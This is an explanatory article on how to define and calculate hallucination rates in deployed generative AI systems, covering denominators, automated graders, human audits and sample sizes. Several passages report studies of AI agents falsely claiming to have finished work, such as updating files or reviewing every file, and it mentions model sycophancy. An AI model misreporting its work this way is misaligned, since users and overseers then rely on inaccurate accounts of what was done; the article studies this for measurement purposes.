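# Metrics for monitoring hallucination rates in deployed generative AI systems

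## What counts as a hallucination and how a rate is calculated

A hallucination, in generative artificial intelligence (AI), is an output that presents something false, or something its sources do not support, as fact. Examples include an invented court case, a wrong date, a detail in a summary that is not in the original article, and a programming assistant's false claim to have run a test. Organisations that provide these systems to customers or staff want to know how often this happens, and most want a single figure. That figure depends on what they count and what they divide by, and those choices alone can change it from 3% to 23%.

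A deployed generative system is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) with other software around it. When a user types a question, the software may search a company's documents and give the model the passages it finds, or let the model use tools such as a web search or a code editor. The model then writes a reply, which may be different if the user asks the same question again. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps with little supervision.

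Replies from a deployed system don't come with a correct answer to check them against. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 6,000 factual questions, each with a short, exact reference answer such as a date or a name. A customer who asks a bank's assistant about overdraft fees supplies no reference answer, and several different replies might serve her equally well. A bank that predicts loan defaults eventually learns who defaulted, but for most chat replies no later event shows whether they were right. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology publication that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of good "ground truth" data among the barriers to monitoring. Verdicts on live outputs tend to be late, expensive or missing. So a production hallucination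 rate nearly always rests on a judgement that a person or another model makes afterwards.

### False outputs and unsupported outputs

Researchers use two standards to judge whether an output is a hallucination. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a factuality hallucination as one that conflicts with what is known about the world, and a faithfulness hallucination as one that departs from the prompt or the documents supplied with it. Definitions differ a little between papers, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the lack of a common framework as an obstacle to comparing results. In monitoring, a checker can assess faithfulness using only the prompt and supplied documents, but needs outside knowledge to assess factuality.

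An output can be true but unsupported by its source, or supported but false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the first. A BBC article reported Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct and also appeared in the summary on the BBC's own page. The same model changed his name to "Zac Goldwin", which was neither supported nor true. In an example of the second, from February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact (*New sources of inaccuracy?*, 2025). The claim was false but had a source, so a checker that only compared the output with that source would have passed it.

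How often unsupported claims are also false has to be measured. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, trained annotators marked up summaries of 500 articles. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the details that models had added from outside the article were wrong. For those systems, "unsupported" was a decent proxy for "false". It is probably a worse one now, because the models trained on the most background text were already the ones whose additions were most often true, and current models are trained on far more. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions that improve a summary, but a hospital that wants replies drawn only from its approved guidelines should count them as hallucinations.

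Agents can also be wrong about their own work. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures people encountered when delegating tasks, one user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). In one session, an agent added code to set up a database and said the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it read. The distinction between false and unsupported matters here too, because Yang and colleagues warn that a claim can go beyond the agent's records and still be true.

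Some sources classify an agent's false reports of completed actions separately from hallucinations. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) calls them overclaims because they are checked against the agent's own record of actions rather than an input document or general knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers factual errors in a section on hallucinations and false reports of completed actions in a section on alignment. Under the broad definition, both count as hallucinations because both leave the user believing something untrue. A team that uses the narrow definition needs a second measure for false reports of actions, because a grader that checks facts about the world will not detect that an agent skipped a file.

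*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's hallucinated actions from its ordinary mistakes. Navigating to the wrong page is a mistake, perhaps caused by poor planning, while trying to click a button that does not exist is a hallucination because the agent made the button up.

### Units and denominators

Suppose a company counts only false statements as hallucinations, and users ask its system 1,000 questions in one week. The system abstains on 200, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know. It answers the other 800 with five claims each, for a total of 4,000 claims. Reviewers find 120 false claims, spread over 60 answers.

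| Numerator | Denominator | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 false claims | 4,000 claims | 3% | How much of the text is false |
| 60 wrong answers | 1,000 questions | 6% | How often a question leads to a wrong answer |
| 60 wrong answers | 800 answers given | 7.5% | How often an answer, once given, contains an error |
| 60 wrong answers | 260 wrong answers and abstentions | 23% | How often the system answers anyway when it fails to answer correctly |

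The arithmetic is right in every row. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 3% and a competitor could truthfully publish the 23%.

The gap between the claim-level and answer-level rates depends on how the errors are distributed across answers. If the same 120 false claims had each appeared in a different answer, 120 answers (15%) would have contained an error, and the claim rate would still be 3%. The claim rate also depends on answer length. If the system added five more true statements to every answer, the claim rate would halve to 1.5%, though users would see as many false claims as before. Even the number of claims is partly a convention, because two careful people can split the same sentence into one claim or three. An answer-level count avoids the splitting problem but treats an answer with one slip the same as an answer with five fabrications. OpenAI's system card uses such a count,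 the "response-level" rate, which is the share of responses that contain any error.

The rate can also be calculated as the share of conversations that contain a wrong answer. If the 1,000 questions came from 250 conversations of four questions each, the 60 wrong answers could be spread across 60 conversations (24%) or concentrated in 15 (6%). A company that cares about how many customers it has misled would want this figure, which can't be calculated from the other rates.

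Abstentions cause most of the trouble with denominators. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, responses to questions with a single right answer fall into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. On one factual test the model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and the older o4-mini on 1%. Dividing errors by answers given, and leaving the abstentions out, therefore roughly doubles the first model's error rate and barely moves the second's. (What scoring of this kind does to a model's tendency to guess belongs with the effects of targets.)

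The 23% in the log follows the formula that Jackson and colleagues chose for their benchmark. They divide incorrect answers by the sum of incorrect answers, partly correct answers and abstentions, which excludes correct answers. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the 61% of questions it failed to get right, or about 49% of all questions. The rate is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article, defined it as incorrect answers divided by total answers but reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those add up to 142%, so they cannot share a denominator. By the benchmark's formula, the model gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

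The formula is a sensible measure of how readily a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, and may well be useful to someone choosing between models. However, a low rate does not indicate knowledge. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the very small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, only because it seldom gives a flatly wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

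The same formula can be misleading when used to monitor a live system over time. Suppose the system in the log improves and correctly answers 100 of the questions it used to decline, while still giving 60 wrong answers. Errors per question stay at 6% and errors per answer fall from 7.5% to 6.7%, but the benchmark-style rate rises from 23% to 37.5%. A milder version of this effect appeared with a real model in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% of them all right, the highest accuracy it had then measured, while the hallucination rate rose to 72.6% from its predecessor's 63.6%. Wrong answers as a share of all questions rose from about 22% to about 24%, an increase of two points, compared with nine points for the hallucination rate.

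The rate for agents also depends on which runs are counted. Smyth and colleagues gave agents sets of files to review and checked which files each one opened. In 409 of 1,140 runs (35.9%), the agent falsely claimed to have done a complete review. Those 409 runs are 52.8% of the 774 in which the agent missed at least one file. Adding the runs in which the agent did not mention the missed files raises that share to 80.4%. A manager can use the 35.9% figure to estimate how often a review of this kind will end in a false assurance. The other two figures measure how honest the final message is when the work is incomplete.

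A hallucination rate also depends on which outputs are counted. OpenAI measures factual errors in conversations that users had flagged as containing them, and warns that the resulting rates should be far higher than those in production. To be useful, a rate therefore needs to be reported with its unit, its definition of an error and its sample, as in "6% of questions, false statements only, random sample of all traffic in the first week of March".

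### Severity

None of these rates reflects how serious the errors are. Of the 60 wrong answers in the log, 57 might misstate a shop's opening hours and three might give a dangerous dose of a drug. The rate would still be 6% if those numbers were reversed. It seems better to count errors separately at each level of severity than to combine them into a severity-weighted total, which can fall even when dangerous errors rise if trivial ones fall enough.

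Some evaluators go further and fail a whole piece of work for a single serious error. In a legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a document with a "material" hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Severity also depends on what the false statement conceals. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed those defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A log of outputs will not always show how severe an error is, because the same wrong fee might do one customer no harm and cause another to miss a payment.

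### Process and outcome, leading and lagging

Operators can monitor a generative system with outcome indicators or process indicators. Outcome indicators measure errors in the output or their consequences, as a hospital does when it counts infections. Process indicators measure whether people or software carried out a safeguard, and how well, as a hospital does when it counts how often staff wash their hands. The distinction goes back to the physician Avedis Donabedian, who in 1966 proposed judging medical care by its structure (staff, equipment, organisation), process and outcomes. Outcomes alone can mislead, because patients sometimes recover despite bad care and die despite good care. Process measures are of little use unless the process improves the outcome.

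Indicators can also be leading or lagging. A leading indicator can change before users are exposed to more errors, while a lagging indicator changes only after errors have reached them. These terms became familiar through industrial safety, particularly after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel concluded that the company had relied mainly on injury rates to judge the safety of its refining processes. Slips and falls were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, and even an accurate count of explosions would have changed only after one had happened.

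The examples in this table show that process versus outcome and leading versus lagging are separate distinctions, though people often use "process" to mean leading and "outcome" to mean lagging.

| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Share of changes to the help documents that an editor checked before they went live | Share of confirmed errors that staff corrected within two days of a user's report |
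| Outcome | Error rate of an unreleased model on replayed past conversations | Share of live answers that reviewers find to be false |

Developers use the term deployment simulation for replaying old conversations through an unreleased model. It is an outcome measure because it counts errors in outputs, and a leading one because no user has seen those outputs. The speed of corrections is a process measure, but a lagging one, because it can't be measured until an error has reached users. All four rates from the invented log belong in the bottom right-hand cell.

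### Sensitivity and specificity

We also assumed that the log's reviewers never make mistakes. In practice, automated graders do much of the labelling. These are models, often called LLM judges, that mark another model's outputs as correct or hallucinated. Two numbers describe a grader's performance: sensitivity, the share of real hallucinations it catches, and specificity, the share of correct outputs it passes. Human reviewers also have a sensitivity and specificity, though organisations measure them less often.

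A grader with a sensitivity of 90% would catch 54 of the 60 wrong answers in the log. With a specificity of 95%, it would pass 703 of the 740 sound answers and wrongly flag the other 37. It would therefore flag 91 answers, giving an apparent rate of 11.4% when the true rate is 7.5%. The apparent rate is too high because the log contains so many more sound answers than wrong ones that, even with the higher specificity, the 37 false flags outnumber the 6 wrong answers the grader misses.

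### Five approaches and three disputes

Organisations monitor hallucinations in five main ways: grading live traffic automatically, which covers the most outputs; having people audit samples of outputs against evidence; forecasting errors before release and watching for early warnings; counting user reports and harm; and measuring whether staff and software carry out the checks meant to prevent errors. Few organisations would rely on only one of these, but budgets are limited and each approach has advocates who would put it first.

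They disagree on three points. The first is whether correcting an automated grader's score for errors like those above can yield the true rate. The second is whether a change in the measured rate reflects a change in the system, since the users, their questions or the grader may have changed instead. The third is how models and people behave once the rate becomes a target.

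## The case for automated grading of live traffic

Automated grading of live traffic uses a second model to check the replies in a sample of real conversations. The best reason to do this is that it measures the errors users encounter. Test results are a poor guide to those errors because hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions asked. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models got as few as 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics. On the paper's own test, which asks hard follow-up questions about law, research, medicine and programming, GPT-5-thinking had an average hallucination rate of 65%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 4.5% for the same model on prompts typical of ChatGPT. The tests used different graders, and the model could search the web only in the last one, but no one could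 have predicted the 4.5% rate from the other two results.

Automated graders can also check far more than people can. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check some 120 claims from 10 responses, which took about 10 hours because the students first had to understand the research papers that the model cited. At that pace, 1,000 responses would take 1,000 hours. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025.

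A random sample is enough to estimate the overall error rate, even for a system that handles billions of messages. If 5% of answers are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, and a sample of 10,000 will usually come within 0.4. The larger sample is mainly useful for breaking the rate down by topic. If the answers are spread evenly over 50 topics, a sample of 1,000 would include about one wrong answer per topic, and a sample of 10,000 would include about 10. An operator needs the larger sample every day to tell whether answers about drug doses got worse after Tuesday's update. Continuous grading also identifies individual bad answers soon after users receive them, so the operator can contact those users.

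### From a conversation to a rate

The operator first decides which conversations are eligible and draws a random sample from them. Chatterji and colleagues did this to study what people use ChatGPT for, drawing about 1.1 million conversations and taking one message from each. The same procedure would work for measuring hallucinations. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of a new version of its chatbot, describes a stratified sample of questions from users seeking information. In a stratified sample, the operator divides the questions into groups and samples from each, so that rare but important questions are sure to appear. The operator then has to weight each group by its share of traffic to get the overall rate right.

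Next, software removes personal data. In the ChatGPT study, a model called Privacy Filter removed identifying details before other models classified the messages, and no researcher read them. This step is harder for hallucination checks. If the grader searches the web, any personal details left in a claim may go to an outside search engine. But if the software removes the name of the clinic a user asked about, the grader can't check the clinic's opening hours.

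A model then splits each response into claims. FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) established this method, and OpenAI has published the full instructions for a later version, which it ran on public test questions. The model lists each factual claim about the real world as a sentence that makes sense by itself, and leaves out fiction, repetition and anything irrelevant to the question. In OpenAI's example, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama becomes six claims, including that he is an American politician. Splitting finely tends to lower the claim-level rate because it adds claims like this one, which hardly any model would get wrong.

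OpenAI passes the claims in batches of 10 to a model with a web browser, which may run up to three searches per claim to find evidence. The model also receives the original question and response so that it can ignore mistakes made in splitting the response into claims. It labels each claim true, false or unsure.

The operator needs a rule for counting claims that the grader labels unsure. Suppose a grader checks 100 claims and labels 5 false and 15 unsure. The hallucination rate is 5% if the operator treats unsure claims as correct, 5.9% if it drops them and 20% if it treats them as hallucinations. An operator that counts unsupported statements as hallucinations has some reason to report 20%, but a claim may be labeled unsure only because the grader's search was poor.

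The last step is to combine the labels into a rate. Fan and colleagues pool the claims from most of their test and divide the hallucinated ones by the total. xAI calculates the share of wrong claims in each response and then averages those shares, as does *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), a study of medical question-answering. The two methods can produce very different rates. If one answer has 2 claims and another has 18, and each answer contains one false claim, the pooled rate is 10% and the average is 28%. Pooling gives long answers more weight, while averaging lets one error in a very short answer count heavily.

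### Checking against documents or the web

In retrieval-augmented generation, an assistant answers from passages in a company's documents, so a grader can compare the answer with those passages. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, includes such a grader in its product LLM Observability. Biswas and Vernier explain how it works in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, an article on Datadog's website.

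The grader receives the question, the passages and the answer, and lists every point on which the answer and the passages disagree. It must quote the relevant words from both for each point, which keeps it close to the text and shows the customer where the problem is. It then labels the disagreement a contradiction or an unsupported claim, or withdraws it if the quotes agree. The grader reasons in free text, a smaller model puts the results into a fixed format, and ordinary code produces the verdict. Customers who want their assistant to add general knowledge can choose to flag only contradictions.

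Biswas and Vernier tested the grader, running on GPT-4o, on 2,700 human-labelled examples. It caught 83% of the hallucinated answers, and 79% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. With a competitor's instructions, the same model caught only 68%, but 91% of its flags were correct. On a second, partly artificial test, the competitor's instructions gave slightly better results on both measures. Datadog sells the product it was testing, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures give only a rough idea of what a buyer would get today.

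A document-based grader takes the documents as true, so it will pass an answer that repeats a fee from a bank's outdated list, or one that faithfully describes the wrong account because the search fetched the wrong page. Biswas and Vernier treat checking the documents as a separate problem, but it is a large one for an operator who wants to know how often users hear something false.

A web-based grader could catch the old fee if the bank has published the new one. How well it works depends on how much it reads. SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim whose support is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues' grader opens web pages and PDFs, and searches for up to five rounds, until it has enough evidence. It agreed with the human reviewers 88% of the time on whether a source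 supported a claim, compared with 82% for SAFE. The test covered only about 120 claims, so the gap is roughly seven claims and the comparison is suggestive at best.

There is better evidence that graders need to read the sources in full. On research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking with web search gave a faulty reference for only 6% of claims, but for 52% of claims the source did not support what the model said about it. A grader that only checked whether the cited papers exist would have missed most of those errors.

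Web searches can't verify material that isn't online. A program may define its own functions, and a grader that searches for one of them by name will find nothing and wrongly flag it as a hallucination. For programming questions, Fan and colleagues therefore give the grader the whole response and ask for a single verdict.

Some researchers combine the two kinds of evidence. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about sound recordings. Its grader relies on a description of the recording and searches the web only when a question requires outside facts that the description lacks. When the supplied reference neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the grader in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* checks the claim against 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. Such a library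 avoids unreliable web pages, but someone has to keep it current.

For most company assistants, it seems best to check claims against the documents first and outside sources second, and to report the two rates separately. A rise in unsupported claims suggests a problem with the model, while a rise in claims that are supported but false suggests a problem with the documents.

### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

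The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, contains one of the clearest published measurements of this kind. OpenAI gave four models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A grading model, also with web access, looked for major and minor factual errors in the responses. OpenAI reported three figures for each model:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
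|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two error rates do not always change together, partly because the claim-level rate includes minor errors and this response-level rate excludes them. If a model's major errors all became minor ones, its claim-level rate would stay the same, but its response-level rate would fall to zero.

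Response length also affects the response-level rate. o3 had a slightly lower claim-level rate than GPT-4o but a higher response-level rate, and it made more claims per response, which gave it more chances to include a major error. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so the gaps between these two models may be noise. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the claim-level rate fell by 65% and the response-level rate by 78%. Slightly shorter answers explain part of the difference between those two drops. The rest suggests that gpt-5-thinking's errors were milder or more concentrated in a few responses, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

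Counting correct claims is a useful check because a model can lower its response-level error rate by saying less. gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, but its rate of responses with a major error was 44% lower, which is probably too large a difference for brevity alone to explain.

OpenAI also had people judge claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be better than the human raters at spotting real errors. That is encouraging, but the raters saw only the extracted claims, so this check could not reveal errors in anything the grader had left out. The 25% disagreement rate is also large compared with error rates of 4.5% to 12.9%, and correcting for a grader's mistakes is a separate problem.

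OpenAI probably generated the GPT-5 models' answers for this test rather than taking them from live traffic, because it released the models on the day it published the card. The card does compare test prompts with live traffic for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On fixed prompts resembling real traffic, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In early live use, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. If the same pattern holds for hallucinations, representative prompts are a fair guide to the size of an improvement.

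xAI has reported a comparable measurement. According to TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users*, the company's rate on real information-seeking questions fell from 12.09% to 4.22% with the new model. This looks very close to OpenAI's 4.5%, but xAI used only information-seeking questions, its own grader and an average over responses, so the two figures say little about which company's model is more accurate.

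OpenAI's more recent cards report on harder material. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, covers fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose these sets to give researchers a sensitive measure of progress, not to estimate a production rate. September's GPT-6 Astra card kept only the flagged conversations. Hard prompts are useful for comparing models because they produce more errors to count, but the results don't show how often a ChatGPT user should expect a wrong answer. The 2025 figures were at least an attempt to estimate that. OpenAI may well still track such a rate internally.

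### What the sample leaves out

A random sample represents only the conversations eligible for it. Chatterji and colleagues left out business, enterprise and education accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. They also left out deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts. An operator that made the same exclusions when measuring hallucinations would learn nothing about users in most workplaces or about schoolchildren, who may ask quite different questions. Suppose the excluded users produce a fifth of the traffic and get wrong answers 10% of the time, compared with 5% for everyone else. The true overall rate is 6%, but the sample will show 5% however large it is.

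A web-based grader also can't read private documents, such as a patient's notes or a company's contracts, and a document-based grader needs permission to read them. Some public websites block automated visitors. Under the instructions that Fan and colleagues wrote for legal questions, a claim does not count as a hallucination if technical problems keep the grader from opening the source. This is fair to the model, but a system that cites many blocked pages may look better than it is. Operators should therefore publish the hallucination rate together with the share of claims they could not check.

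Evidence also goes out of date. If a web page still shows last year's interest rate, a grader that relies on it will mark a correct new answer as wrong. A grader that checks January's answers in March will also mark an answer as wrong if it was right in January but no longer matches the web. Grading soon after the reply and recording the date of each source reduce both problems.

Long conversations are easy to undercount. Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations became more common in later turns on legal, research and medical questions, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer to a research question reappeared later. (In programming the rate fell, probably because the requests became narrower.)

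Taking one message from each conversation, as Chatterji and colleagues did, gives long conversations too little weight for this purpose. If nine conversations have one reply each and a tenth has 11, the long conversation contains 55% of the replies but supplies 10% of the sample. The operator can correct for this by weighting each sampled reply by the number of replies in its conversation. The grader also needs the earlier turns, since it can't check a reply such as "yes, the second one" without them.

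Cost limits how much an operator can grade. The *HalluHard* grader's web searches cost about $0.11 for 10 responses, not including the cost of the grading model. At that price, searches for every ChatGPT message in June 2025 would have cost about $29 million a day, although many messages contain no facts to check. Searches for a daily sample of 10,000 responses would cost about $110.

Document-based grading needs no web searches, so it can cover more traffic for the same money. Datadog decided against methods that generate the answer several times and compare the versions, because they often cost five to ten times as much. Fan and colleagues saved money by checking only five randomly chosen claims from each response. This sampling works well for measuring a claim-level rate but not a response-level rate, because a response with 20 claims and one serious error would pass three times out of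 four.

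## The case for human audits

In a human audit, people check a planned sample of outputs against evidence. They can check far fewer outputs than an automated grader can, and each check costs much more. The main argument for human audits is that many claims can only be settled by someone who knows the subject and can see the evidence.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a human review of 1,469 responses from a tool that advises clinicians in African primary care. The reviewers found hallucinations in 50 responses (3.4%). In one, the tool read "FGC" in a patient's notes as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". In another, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. An automated grader that relied on general medical guidance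 could easily have made the same mistake about the oxygen level.

Developers also need human labels to test their automated graders, as the Datadog and *HalluHard* tests did. If the labels are wrong, the grader's score will be wrong too. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) inserted 24 possible diagnoses into medical records, using diagnosis codes to pick ones the records should not have supported, and checked whether a model repeated them in its summaries. A clinician accepted only 14 of the 24 as real errors. A grader scored against the original list would have been penalized for passing the other 10.

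Human labels are not always better than a grader's, though, as OpenAI found with raters who saw only isolated claims. Auditors would reply that raters with the full conversation and the right training would do better. That is plausible, but it means an audit's accuracy depends on what its raters see and how they are trained.

### Designing an audit

An audit of a live system should start with a random sample of the replies that users received, along with the evidence as it stood at the time. Many published audits use other material. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) used GPT-4, now an old model, to write new summaries of 100 randomly chosen emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries. Random selection makes the sample representative of that hospital's emergency visits, but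 the 42% comes from an experiment rather than a system that doctors were using.

Reviewers also need a written definition of an error, with examples. If a patient describes symptoms and the model's note names the likely condition, a strict reviewer would mark the diagnosis as unsupported, while a doctor might see it as ordinary reasoning. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference is not the same as fabrication, and that most studies of clinical notes have ignored the difference. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources but did not combine their results into one estimate because their definitions varied so much.

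Training helps reviewers apply a definition consistently. The seven physicians in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) received standardised training to rate 779 summaries. Reviewers should also write down why they marked something as an error. In the African audit, the reasons given for 20 of the 50 hallucinations were too vague to classify.

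The definition of hallucination should specify how omissions are treated. Leaving out a drug allergy is not a hallucination, but it can do as much harm as inventing one. The medical reference service epocrates reports on a hospital pilot of AI-drafted summaries in which missing information was the most common problem, at 25%, followed by factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at 2%. For an operator that counts all false statements as hallucinations, the 2% figure would be far too low because it excludes the factual mistakes. The operator would also need a separate figure for omissions.

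At least two people should review each output without conferring, and the team should measure how often they agree. Simple agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 outputs and each flags 20, but only 10 of the flagged outputs are the same. They agree on 980 outputs, or 98%. However, two people who each flagged 2% at random would agree about 96% of the time, because both would pass nearly everything. A statistic called Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

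κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. When only half of the errors each reviewer finds are also found by the other, a kappa of 0.49 describes their agreement better than a raw agreement rate of 98%.

The team should also choose a rule for disagreements before the review starts. In this example, the hallucination rate is 1% if both reviewers must flag an output and 3% if one flag is enough. Often, a third, more senior reviewer decides the disputed cases.

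Having two reviewers also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first found. If she caught half of all the errors, her 20 flags imply a total of 40, of which the two reviewers together found 30. The rate would then be 4%, higher than under either rule. This assumes that every flag is correct and that all errors are equally easy to spot. Both reviewers are likely to miss subtle errors, so the estimated total will often be too low.

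High agreement on one question doesn't guarantee it on another. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, the clinician and the study's evaluator agreed in 22 of 24 cases on whether a summary had repeated an inserted diagnosis (kappa 0.83), but the same clinician rejected 10 of the 24 supposed errors. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) found that agreement between clinicians varied with the model and with the quality they were rating. A single kappa for the whole audit may therefore hide the questions on which reviewers disagree most.

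Reviewers should not know which model wrote an output, since someone who expects the new model to be better may look less carefully for its mistakes. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that 22 senior physicians in another San Francisco study compared summaries by doctors and by language models without knowing which were which. Including human work also provides a useful baseline, because an auditor who checks only the AI's work might conclude that it is unusually error-prone. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians reported 11 errors in the AI's summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians.

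The corrections staff make in their normal work are no substitute for an audit. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot in which junior doctors edited AI-written summaries less than human-written ones, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones.

Finally, reviewers should grade each error for severity, because a low hallucination rate can go with a high share of serious errors. In the San Francisco audit, 42% of emergency summaries contained a hallucination, but reviewers gave the errors a mean score of 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three errors of any kind scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. An audit of clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found hallucinations in only 1.47% of 12,999 sentences,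 but clinicians judged that 44% of those hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two audits used different units and different thresholds for harm, so they don't show which system was safer.

### How many outputs to check

The number of outputs to check depends on the expected error rate (p) and on how precise the estimate has to be (d, the margin on either side). For the usual 95% confidence level, the formula for a random sample is:

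n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To estimate a rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, auditors need to check about 3,000 outputs (3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005²). Halving the margin to a quarter of a point would take four times as many, about 12,000.

If two reviewers each spend 10 minutes on every output, auditing 3,000 outputs takes 1,000 hours, and 10 minutes may not be enough. According to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, one in five patients admitted to hospital has a record about as long as *Moby-Dick*. To save money, a team could have one person review everything and a second review a random 500. The team would still learn how often reviewers disagree, but would have fewer chances to catch mistakes in the other 2,500.

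The error rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 outputs and a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so auditors who find no errors in 300 outputs can only say that the rate is probably below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n.

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports no confirmed hallucinations in 135 letters asking insurers to approve treatment. Even if experts had checked every letter thoroughly, the true rate could be as high as 2.2%. The researchers reviewed only five in detail, and finding no hallucinations in five letters is compatible with a rate of up to 45%. They also acknowledge that their prompts were highly structured and that hallucinations may be more common in real use.

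Small samples are just as unreliable for comparing systems. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, a blinded study of five systems, found hallucination rates from 3.3% to 10%. Each system answered only 50 questions, so the gap between the lowest and highest rates is roughly the difference between two bad answers and five, which could easily be due to chance.

Claim-level rates need larger samples than the formula suggests, because claims from the same output tend to be right or wrong together. If the model misreads one date, several claims may be false. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per output and ρ measures how similar the verdicts within an output are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 60 claims per output and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is about 4, so 4,000 claims give as much information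 as about 1,000 independent ones.

### Rare and serious errors

Simple random samples are inefficient for measuring rare, serious errors. Suppose 2% of a health assistant's answers are about drug doses. A random sample of 3,000 answers would include about 60 on doses. If 3% of dose answers were dangerously wrong, reviewers would expect to find about two, which is too few to measure the rate.

With a stratified sample, the auditors could check 1,500 dose answers and 1,500 others. Suppose they find 45 dangerous errors in the first group and two in the second. They now know that the rate for dose answers is about 3%, give or take 0.9 points. The raw total of 47 errors in 3,000 answers (1.6%) is far too high as an overall rate, however, because dose answers make up half of the sample and only 2% of the traffic. The auditors have to weight each group by its share of traffic:

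0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 0.13% = 0.19%

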